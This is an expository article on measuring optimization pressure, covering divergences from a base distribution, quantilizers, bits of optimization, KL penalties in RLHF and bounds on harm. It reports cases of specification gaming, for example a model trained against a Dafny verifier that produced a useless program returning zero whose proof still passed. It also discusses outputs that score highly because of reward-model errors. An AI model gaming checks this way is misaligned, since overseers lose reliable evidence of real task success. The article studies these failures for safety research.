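# Measuring optimization pressure: bits of selection, divergence from a base distribution, and bounds on harm

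## Base distributions, selection and divergence

Optimization pressure is the degree to which selecting outputs for high scores makes some outputs more likely than they were before. The outputs may be sentences from a language model, computer programs, candidate drugs or plans for a robot. The base distribution is the probability of a generator producing each output before selection. Sampling many outputs and keeping the high scorers changes this distribution. AI safety researchers use several measures from statistics of how far one distribution is from another to ask how much selection is safe.

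Suppose an engineer wants the most useful output from a large pool. Every output in the pool has passed a formal safety check, but the check does not cover everything that could go wrong. The practical question is how hard to let software search the pool, since a light search will miss useful outputs and a hard search may select the very outputs that score well because of something the check left out.

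### Safety checks with gaps

Formal checks of this kind are central to "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes methods for building systems with such guarantees among its research areas.

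The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and specifications often fall short. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks whether a program provably meets a written contract. Training raised the average reward from the verifier on held-out tasks from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read a handful of the resulting programs and found one, for a task about packing cowbells, that always returned zero. The program was useless, but its proof was correct because the contract required only that the answer be zero or more. Tan also had another language model grade 2,334 Dafny tasks, and only 1,149 passed a filter for specifications that matched the task, were not trivial and did not give away too much of the answer.

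The problem extends beyond Dafny contracts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on the formal verification of AI agents' plans, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong.

Tan's model trained against the verifier itself. In the engineer's case, the problem arises one step later, from a second score. A program that returns zero is very fast, so a search for the fastest verified program would rank it near the top. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimize stops there. They also warn that a proxy for harm may match human judgement in ordinary situations and yet stop matching it once the proxy becomes the target of optimization. But applying a second score to outputs that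 all satisfy the specification restores the pressure, which now acts on whatever the specification omitted.

### A five-output example

Let P be the base distribution, restricted here to outputs that passed the verifier, which itself changes the distribution. Let Q be the distribution of outputs after the optimizer has selected among them. The score is the measurable quantity that the optimizer optimizes, an imperfect proxy for what people want. Harm is the damage an output does that neither the score nor the verifier captures, and it is nonnegative.

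Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five outputs, each with a base probability, a score and a true reward. The rarest output, e, has the highest score, 1.00, but a true reward of only 0.10. Suppose in addition that e does one unit of harm and the other four do none. The base-rate harm, the expected harm under P, is then 0.005.

Best-of-4 selection draws four outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The probability that none of the four is e is 0.995 to the fourth power, or 0.980, so best-of-4 returns e with probability 0.020. Selection by cut-off instead discards the lowest-scoring 80% of the base distribution and draws once from the remaining outputs, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. In this example, the remaining outputs are c, d and e.

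| Output | Base probability | Score | Best-of-4 probability | Density ratio | Cut-off probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.347 | 1.16 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.440 | 2.75 | 0.800 | 5 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.131 | 3.74 | 0.175 | 5 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 3.97 | 0.025 | 5 |

The density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output x. The expected harm under Q equals the average, under P, of harm times the density ratio. Only e is harmful here, so expected harm is multiplied by the density ratio of e, rising to 0.020 under best-of-4 and 0.025 under the cut-off.

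The engineer does not know which outputs are harmful. If she did, she could look up their density ratios or delete the outputs. Instead, she needs a limit on the density ratios as a whole, and there is more than one way to summarize them in a single number.

### Four ways to measure the shift

The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. Dividing a figure in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

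KL belongs to a larger family, the Rényi divergences, each with an order α. For an order other than one, with r as the density ratio, the definition is

Rényi divergence of order α = ln( average under Q of r^(α−1) ) / (α−1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, large density ratios count for more, and in the limit of infinite order the divergence becomes the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the average under P of the squared density ratio, minus one. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared itself has no logarithm, so it is not measured in nats or bits.

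All four describe a kind of typical density ratio under Q. KL is the logarithm of the ratios' geometric mean, order 2 is the logarithm of their ordinary mean, and the max-divergence is the logarithm of their maximum. The values for the five outputs are below.

| Measure | Best-of-4 | Cut-off at the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.57 nats (0.82 bits) | 1.61 nats (2.32 bits) |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.78 nats (1.13 bits) | 1.61 nats (2.32 bits) |
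| Max-divergence | 1.38 nats (1.99 bits) | 1.61 nats (2.32 bits) |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.19 | 4 |

The best-of-4 figures rise from KL to order 2 to the max-divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that Rényi divergences never decrease as the order increases. An upper bound on the max-divergence is therefore also an upper bound on KL, but the max-divergence can exceed a bound on KL, sometimes by a large amount.

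### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments changes what a limit on it would prevent. KL(Q‖P), the version defined above, is an average over outputs weighted by their probability under the selected distribution Q, while KL(P‖Q) weights them by their probability under the base distribution P.

Suppose an optimizer tosses a fair coin, returning an ordinary draw from the base distribution of the five outputs on heads and e on tails. The probability of harm rises from 0.5% to just over 50%, while KL(Q‖P) is 1.97 nats and KL(P‖Q) is 0.67 nats. As e becomes rarer under the base distribution and the optimizer's rule stays the same, KL(Q‖P) grows without limit, but KL(P‖Q) never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is because KL(P‖Q) is an average over the base distribution, which gives almost no weight to e, the output whose probability the optimizer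 increases. Capping KL(P‖Q) is therefore a poor way to limit rare, harmful outputs.

The two divergences also differ in when they are infinite. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an output that P never produces. Wahi points out that a language model under ordinary sampling gives every finite sequence some probability, however small, so in practice KL(Q‖P) is more often very large than infinite. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q never produces an output that P does. The cut-off in the table makes KL(P‖Q) infinite by discarding a and b, although discarding outputs is usually harmless.

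Papers name the two directions of KL divergence inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Wahi calls KL(Q‖P) the "forward KL", but Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses that name for KL(P‖Q). Van Erven and Harremoës swap the letters when they treat selection, using P for the shifted distribution. From here on, "KL divergence" without qualification means KL(Q‖P).

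### One in a million, one in a thousand

The numbers that matter for safety are more extreme than those in a table of five outputs. The arguments that follow all assume that a verified output has a one-in-a-million probability of being harmful, and that the optimizer draws at random from the top-scoring thousandth of verified outputs.

An output right at the cut-off is a one-in-a-thousand result, and that probability gives a first measure of the optimization pressure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He defines the optimization behind a result, in bits, as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well by default. A one-in-four result corresponds to 2 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand result to 9.97 bits, or 6.91 nats.

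The divergences have the same value. The outputs that pass the cut-off have a combined probability of 0.001 under P and 1 under Q, and their relative proportions are unchanged. Each is therefore exactly 1,000 times more likely under Q, while every other output has a density ratio of zero and no weight in an average under Q. The average log ratio under Q is therefore ln 1,000, which is 6.91. Raising the ratio to the power α−1, taking the logarithm and dividing by α−1 also gives ln 1,000, whatever α is. Van Erven and Harremoës state the general result that when Q is P restricted to some set, the Rényi divergence of every order is the logarithm of one over the probability of that set. This is why the cut-off column in the five-output table shows 1.61 nats three times.

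This coincidence explains much of the confusion between the measures. When optimization means keeping the top thousandth, the improbability, the average divergence and the cap on the largest density ratio are all about ten bits, so someone who pictures optimization this way can speak of ten bits without saying which measure they mean.

Drawing 1,000 outputs and keeping the best differs from sampling only from the top thousandth of the base distribution. The best of 1,000 draws falls outside the top thousandth about 37% of the time, and its density ratio to the base distribution varies with the score. The ratio is close to 1,000 for the highest scorers, 368 at the edge of the top thousandth and 0.04 at the edge of the top hundredth. This comparison follows from formulas Mroueh derives for best-of-n.

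| Measure | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the best of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) | 6.91 nats | 5.91 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 6.91 nats | 6.22 nats |
| Max-divergence | 6.91 nats | 6.91 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 999 | 499 |
| Reversed KL, KL(P‖Q) | infinite | 992 nats |

The KL entry in the best-of-n column comes from the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which is exact when scores vary continuously and every output has its own score. For a finite set of outputs it is only an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the formula and the true divergence grows without limit. Wahi's five outputs show how that can happen. At n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats and the exact value is 0.57. As n grows, the formula's value keeps rising, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 200,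 or 5.30 nats, which is its value when the selected distribution puts all its probability on e, an output with a base probability of one in 200.

The coin-tossing optimizer has a KL divergence of 1.97 nats and raises the probability of harm from 0.5% to 50%. A clean cut-off with the same KL divergence would make no output more than 7.2 times as likely as before, so it could raise the probability of harm to 3.6% at most. Two optimizers can stay within the same KL budget and differ in the probability of harm by more than a factor of ten, so it matters which quantity a budget limits.

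### Five views on what to limit

There are five main views on how to measure or limit optimization. Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how improbable the result was, in bits. Much work on training language models instead limits the average divergence from the base distribution, usually KL divergence. Supporters of the quantilizer would limit how much more likely any single output can become than it was under the base distribution. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer as an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution. This caps the increase at a factor of 1/q, so in the running example the probability of harm could be at most one in a thousand. A fourth view holds that the right divergence depends on what people know about the harm, especially about its extremes. The fifth holds that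 no distance from a base distribution makes selection safe, because a short move in the wrong direction can be worse than a long one in a harmless direction.

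## First view: measure how improbable the result was

An observer who knows what a skilled agent wants can often predict the outcome without predicting the agent's actions. Yudkowsky based his method on this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. It also requires a measure over the outcomes, which for a finite list can be a simple count. In his formula for bits, log₂(1/p), the probability p is then the share of outcomes at least as good as the result.

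Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely and have utilities from 0 to 7, which measure how much the agent values them. If the agent brings about the second-best outcome, that counts as 2 bits, because only two of the eight outcomes, or one in four, are at least that good. The best outcome counts as 3 bits, the outcome with utility 4 as 1 bit, and the worst as 0 bits.

Bits add up over independent problems. An agent that hits a one-in-four target in one problem and a one-in-eight target in another has hit a one-in-32 target overall, so 2 bits plus 3 bits make 5. This assumes that "at least as good" means at least as good in both problems. The total can differ if the agent cares only about the sum of the two utilities. Suppose each problem has eight equally likely outcomes, with the same eight utilities in both, and the agent gets the second-best outcome in one and the best in the other. Three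 of the 64 combinations have a sum at least as high, so the total is about 4.4 bits.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that, because bits are additive, a machine that solves the same puzzle twice gets twice the bits, although it is no stronger than before. *Optimization*, a glossary from Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, distinguishes the amount of optimization, which it counts in bits, from "optimization power", which it defines as optimization per unit of time.

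Yudkowsky also treats the bits as evidence. They measure how surprising the result would be if nothing were optimizing, so a very improbable result suggests that something is. Another commenter objected that this repeats a common mistake with p-values, because the evidence depends on the result's probability with an optimizer compared with its probability without one. If any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer is present, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

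### The same formula in biology and search theory

Biologists use Yudkowsky's formula under the name "functional information". In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) credit the idea to Jack Szostak and coworkers and define it as the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of configurations that perform some function at least as well as a given one. An RNA strand of 100 nucleotides has 4^100 possible sequences, so a sequence that outperforms all the others carries 200 bits. Wong and colleagues concede that nobody can currently compute the figure for most complex evolving systems, because it depends on how well every possible configuration would perform.

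Search theorists fix the target in advance and measure how much more often one method hits it than another. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) uses a quantity called active information, which is log₂(q/p), where p is the probability that a baseline search succeeds and q is the probability that the improved search does. If the improved search always succeeds, this equals Yudkowsky's bits for that target. The paper proves that at most a 2^−b share of all possible search strategies gains b bits or more, so at most one in 1,024 gains ten bits or more. This holds because the success rate averaged over all strategies is the baseline rate, so only a few strategies can be far above it. The bound gives equal weight to all strategies, but engineers do not choose their strategies at random.

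Active information comes close to what the engineer with the verified pool wants. If the target is the set of harmful outputs, active information is the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied the probability of harm. In the running example it is at most 9.97 bits. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) gives ways to estimate active information from repeated independent runs. But an estimate requires someone to recognize when an output is in the target set, and the engineer does not know which outputs are harmful.

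### Objections to counting bits

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) whether anyone had a fully defined measure. He noted that the count of bits reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. Commenters replied that this mismatch is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the maximum value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most the last 1%.

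Armstrong's other objections concern the definition itself. An agent that must print a whole number and prefers smaller numbers will print zero. If the printer can handle ten digits, zero is the best of 10^10 outcomes and scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66 bits, although the task is just as easy. Adding worse options makes the agent look more powerful. Wong and colleagues accept the same effect in biology, where they count an expanding space of possibilities as one of two ways functional information can grow.

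*Towards Measures of Optimisation* weights outcomes by their probability under a base distribution, which removes part of this problem because answers that the base distribution never produces no longer count. But the number of bits still depends on how bad the base distribution is. If someone replaces half of a generator's output with low-scoring answers, every good output gains exactly one bit.

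Uncertain results are harder to score because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough information to rank gambles. Suppose the agent in the eight-outcome example has a 50% chance of the best outcome (3 bits) and a 50% chance of the one with utility 4 (1 bit). If bits worked like entropy, the gamble would score the average of 2 bits plus 1 bit for the uncertainty. That total of 3 bits cannot be right, because it equals the score for getting the best outcome for certain. The plain average of 2 bits puts the gamble level with the second-best outcome. If the utility of the best outcome rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than the second-best outcome, but both still score 2 bits because the order has not changed. If the utility of the second-best outcome then rises to just under ten trillion, the gamble becomes far worse than that outcome, and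 both scores again stay the same.

Adding every possible gamble to the list of outcomes does not help either. There are infinitely many gambles, and getting the best outcome for certain is a single point among them, so its share is zero and it scores infinite bits. Averaging then gives infinite bits to any gamble with a nonzero chance of the best outcome. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimization, defends the infinite score in the discussion of his *draft introduction to optimization*. He argues that if outcomes are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and lower is better, hitting exactly 0 really would be infinitely surprising.

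The baseline is harder to specify. The bits should compare the result with what would have happened without optimization, but a complete description of the world includes whether the optimizer exists. A world with the optimizer is therefore never the same outcome as a world without it, and somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* drew a reply that addresses this kind of worry with the example of a tidying robot. If the robot's owner thinks the room would have had a one-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot leaves it tidy, the robot has achieved 11 bits. In principle she could test this with a controlled experiment on two identical rooms. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) suggests comparing an agent with a chosen reference agent, which may do nothing.

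The baseline is much clearer for language models. The base distribution is a program, and anyone who has it can draw as many unselected outputs as they like. This is a good reason to study selection from a generator's outputs before trying to measure how optimized a whole world is.

### Effort, and goals invented afterwards

Bits of optimization don't measure how much effort or how many resources a result took. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin will not come up heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin and build a structure around the sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone, and it would still score about 1 bit. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few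 lines of code can do it. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song. This task is much harder, but it scores lower because far more strings qualify.

Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical bits looks easy because people see the short program at once. A searcher who could only submit strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. He thinks a measure of how impressive a solution is should come later, built from the simpler notion of bits. That is a fair defense of the definition, but it leaves the measure unable to compare algorithms. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post made this point with subtraction and Boolean satisfiability, a hard logic problem. If instances of both are chosen so that a random guess has the same chance of success, a pocket calculator and a machine that solves every satisfiability problem would score the same number of bits.

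Recent measures of intelligence again account for the resources used. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) divides the resources a random walk would need to reach the goal by the resources the organism uses, then takes the base-10 logarithm. It estimates that even simple organisms search from two hundred to a sextillion (10^21) times more efficiently than chance, or about 2.3 to 21 on this scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts the actions a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that number with the human one. Resource use matters little to the engineer with the verified pool, because keeping the best of 1,000 draws gives the same selected distribution on a cheap computer as on an expensive one.

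A more basic problem is that someone can choose the preference ordering after seeing the result. Altair's *introduction to optimization* points out that any system counts as a strong optimizer if the path it followed is taken as the ordering. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) restates a measure by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that penalizes complicated goals. The measure is the length of the shortest program for a policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the observed one, minus the length of the goal's description. A goal made up to fit random behavior takes about as long to describe as the behavior itself, so the difference is small or zero.

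MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a goal predicts behavior. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time. For each level of success, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. They pick the one that best predicts the mouse's behavior and measure how much better it predicts than a coin toss. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 nats, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

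In this example, the score equals the KL divergence of the mouse's behavior from choosing by coin toss. In general, the score is the behavior's KL divergence from random behavior minus its divergence from the best-fitting goal-directed policy, so it can never exceed the first divergence.

### Six conditions on a measure

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon did for information. They wrote down six conditions for a measure that depends on the default distribution, the distribution the agent brings about and the agent's utility function:

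- Small changes in any of the three make only small changes in the measure.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- An action that mixes two others at random scores the weighted average of their scores.

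The conditions on multiplying and adding are there because utility, like temperature, has no natural unit or zero point. Together, the six conditions leave almost no freedom in choosing a measure, though each looks harmless on its own. The averaging condition requires the score to be the average of some value attached to each outcome. Higher expected utility always scores higher, so these values must rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the values are the original utilities, up to a change of unit and zero point. The zero point has to be the default expected utility, so the measure is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by some unit.

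One possible unit, which fits a suggestion in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution. An action that raises expected utility by two standard deviations would score 2. This number is reasonable to report, but it adds little information beyond expected utility. The proof does not rule out a unit that depends on the default distribution in a more informative way, though such a unit may not exist.

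Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the conditions on multiplying, adding and averaging if an uncertain result is scored by its average number of bits. It fails the other three. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel illustrate one of these failures with an example that has three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle one log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits, and the best one log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

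| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Sure thing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Gamble | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 |

The gamble scores more bits than the sure thing, even though its expected utility is lower than that of either the sure thing or doing nothing. Doing nothing also scores more bits than the sure thing, which is the only action in the table that makes things better.

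In the running example too, an output drawn with no selection has a nonzero score. When scores vary continuously, it averages 1.44 bits because some draws are lucky. A draw from the top thousandth averages 11.4 bits, of which 9.97 come from reaching the cut-off and 1.44 from luck beyond it. Anyone who reports average bits should subtract the 1.44 first.

### The least disturbance that would have done as well

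Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested a measure that drops the averaging condition. It is the KL divergence between the default distribution and the distribution closest to it among those with expected utility at least as high as the agent achieved. An agent therefore gets credit only for the smallest change from the default that would have achieved as much expected utility.

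For the sure thing in the table, the closest distribution gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its expected utility is 3, and its divergence from the default is (1/3) ln(4/3), which is 0.096 nats or 0.14 bits. Garrabrant's idea covers only improvements. For actions that make things worse, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the smallest disturbance that would restore the default expected utility. The gamble then scores −0.02 bits and doing nothing scores zero, so the measure ranks all three actions correctly.

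The divergence here is KL(P‖Q), whereas limits on optimization normally use KL(Q‖P). An agent that guarantees the best of the three outcomes rules out the other two, so it scores infinity. Under KL(Q‖P), it would score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

The measure is also weak as a safety limit, because an agent that makes drastic changes for a modest gain gets a low score. The sure thing has a KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), of 1.58 bits from the default but scores only 0.14, because a much smaller change would have achieved the same expected utility. A ceiling on Garrabrant's measure would therefore limit how much an agent achieves but not its side effects.

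### Utility as description length

John Wentworth connects optimization to data compression in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes that are more probable under a model, so an outcome with probability m takes log₂(1/m) bits. Wentworth keeps the code fixed and lets the agent change the world so that the world's description gets shorter.

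For a finite set of outcomes, every utility function has a matching code, based on giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, and so probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. The middle outcome, which is the sure thing, takes 1.64 bits to describe, while an even gamble between the other two takes 2.64 bits on average. This one-bit difference equals the difference in expected utility, and minimizing expected description length is the same as maximizing expected utility.

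The description length is also the sum of the outcomes' entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are, and their KL divergence from the model. In this example the sure thing and the gamble have the same divergence, 1.64 bits, and the gamble's extra bit is all entropy. Wentworth concludes that a utility maximizer works to make the world more predictable and more like a particular model.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects this as a way to count bits of optimization, because the number depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling all the utilities leaves the agent's choices unchanged but makes the difference between the two actions 2 bits. Wentworth's formula also has a problem for safety, because its divergence is the distance to the distribution the agent is aiming for, while a limit on optimization needs the distance from the distribution the agent started with.

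### From bits to harm

The improbability of a result depends only on where the result ranks. Suppose an optimizer always returns the same verified output, whose score is exactly the median. Half of the base distribution scores at least as well, so this counts as 1 bit of optimization. If that output is harmful, selection has raised the probability of harm from one in a million to certainty. An optimizer that draws at random from the top thousandth averages 11.4 bits, but its probability of causing harm is at most one in a thousand. A ceiling of 5 bits, for example, would allow the first optimizer and forbid the second, even though the second is safer.

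The random draw protects the engineer in the second case because it makes no output more than a thousand times as likely as before. The quantilizer turns bits into a limit on harm in the same way, by restricting the selected distribution Q as well as the rank of the result.

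## Second view: limit the average divergence from the base

Developers of language models already restrict the selected distribution Q, usually by limiting its KL divergence from the base. The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so training on its score alone can produce outputs that score highly because of those mistakes.

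Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added a penalty for this reason. They trained a version of GPT-2 to maximize

score(x) − β ln( Q(x)/P(x) ),

where Q is the model in training, P is the model as it was before, and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over Q's outputs, this is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the human judges looked only at style.

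The penalty is easy to compute, and computing it doesn't require knowing which outputs are harmful. A language model assigns a log-probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Running the same text through the base model gives a second set of log-probabilities, and the differences add up to the log density ratio. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this token-by-token estimate as part of the typical procedure.

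Developers can also aim for a chosen divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, to reach a target. The target was 6 nats when they trained for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats KL divergence as the measure of "how much optimization we have done".

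The penalty is still part of the standard method described in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), but developers who train models to reason often leave it out. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, drops it, following an earlier method called DAPO. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty preserved factual accuracy and the match between a model's confidence and its correctness, but that training without it brought larger gains on mathematics problems. Some reasoning methods keep the penalty in a modified form. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for example, varies the KL budget with the difficulty of the problem.

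### The base distribution, reweighted

Without a penalty, the way to get the highest expected score is to return the top-scoring output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. With the penalty, the best distribution has a simple formula:

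G(x) = P(x) e^(s(x)/β) / Z,

where s(x) is the score and Z is the average of e^(s/β) under P, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score.

The proof takes a few lines. Taking the logarithm of the formula and solving for the score gives

s(x) = β [ ln G(x) − ln P(x) + ln Z ].

Averaging both sides under any distribution Q turns the log differences into KL divergences:

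E_Q[s] = β [ KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖G) + ln Z ].

Here E_Q means the average under Q. Moving the first divergence to the left gives the quantity that the developers want to maximize:

E_Q[s] − β KL(Q‖P) = β ln Z − β KL(Q‖G).

The term β ln Z is the same for every Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the right-hand side is largest when Q equals G. Mroueh notes that a hard ceiling on KL leads to a formula of the same kind, with β chosen so that the divergence equals the ceiling.

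In the five-output example, a β of 0.2 multiplies the weight of output e, which scores 1.00, by exp(5), or about 148. Output a scores zero, so its weight stays the same. After division by Z, which is 16.3, output e has a probability of 4.6%, up from 0.5%. The expected score rises from 0.30 to 0.75, and the KL divergence from the base is 0.95 nats.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence. Their reading also covers strict filters. If acceptable outputs score zero and all others score minus infinity, the formula returns the base distribution restricted to acceptable outputs, as in the engineer's verified pool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that an output the base never produces stays impossible, whatever its score.

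A trained model may earn less reward than the ideal distribution given by the formula. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that distribution by drawing many samples from the base and reweighting them. After two million training samples, their model's reward was still well below the ideal at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### A bound on expected harm

The identity in the proof holds for any quantity in place of the score. Let c(x) be the harm an output does, and write λ for 1/β. The identity becomes

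E_Q[c] = ( KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖G) + ln E_P[e^(λc)] ) / λ,

where G is now the base distribution reweighted toward harm. Nobody has to build this distribution, because its only role is in the term −KL(Q‖G), which is zero or negative. Dropping that term can only make the right-hand side larger. If KL(Q‖P) is at most D, then

E_Q[c] ≤ ( D + ln E_P[e^(λc)] ) / λ.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every positive λ, so the tightest bound comes from the λ that minimizes the right-hand side. A small λ makes D/λ large, while a large λ gives more weight to the worst outputs in the base distribution, which raises the second term from the average harm toward the maximum.

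In the running example, c is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the probability of harm under the base distribution is one in a million, and D is 6.91 nats. The bound on the probability of harm is then 0.69 at λ = 10, 0.55 at λ = 14 and 0.65 at λ = 20. The bound is smallest very close to λ = 14.

The bound is useful for safety because it covers every optimizer that stays within the KL budget, including ones nobody has thought of. The only fact about harm it requires is the average of e^(λc) under the base distribution, which must be finite for some λ. If harm is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every λ, and a KL budget gives no bound. For light-tailed quantities, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit bounds the mean, and that the change in the mean shrinks to zero as the limit does.

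Hahami and colleagues use the same mathematics to handle doubt about the reward model. They imagine an opponent who can shift the distribution of possible rewards for an output toward low values, with a penalty of β for each nat of divergence. The opponent minimizes the expected reward plus the penalty, and the minimum is −β ln E[e^(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward. If eight of ten reward models give an output 1 and two give it 0, the plain average is 0.8. The minimum is 0.70 when β is 1 and 0.16 when β is 0.1, because a smaller penalty lets the opponent put more weight on the two models that gave 0.

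### Pinsker's inequality and the exact bound

When harm has a bounded range, a simpler formula follows. If c always lies in an interval of width M, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma says that ln E_P[e^(λc)] is at most λ E_P[c] + λ²M²/8. Putting this into the bound and choosing the best λ gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + M √(D/2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which Wahi uses to bound how far optimization can increase a scorer's average error. The formula requires only the range of harm and its average under the base, but it gives a loose bound for rare events. In the running example, harm has a range of 1, so the formula allows an increase of √(6.91/2), or 1.86, in a probability that cannot exceed 1. The bound is uninformative here for any budget above 2 nats.

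For the probability of a harmful event, there is an exact answer. Let p be the probability of harm under the base and q the probability after optimization. Grouping the outputs into two classes, harmful and harmless, can only lower the KL divergence between two distributions, so

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ≤ D.

The left-hand side is the binary KL divergence, which is the divergence between two biased coin flips. The largest q that satisfies the inequality is the highest probability of harm possible within the budget. The table lists this probability for a base rate of one in a million.

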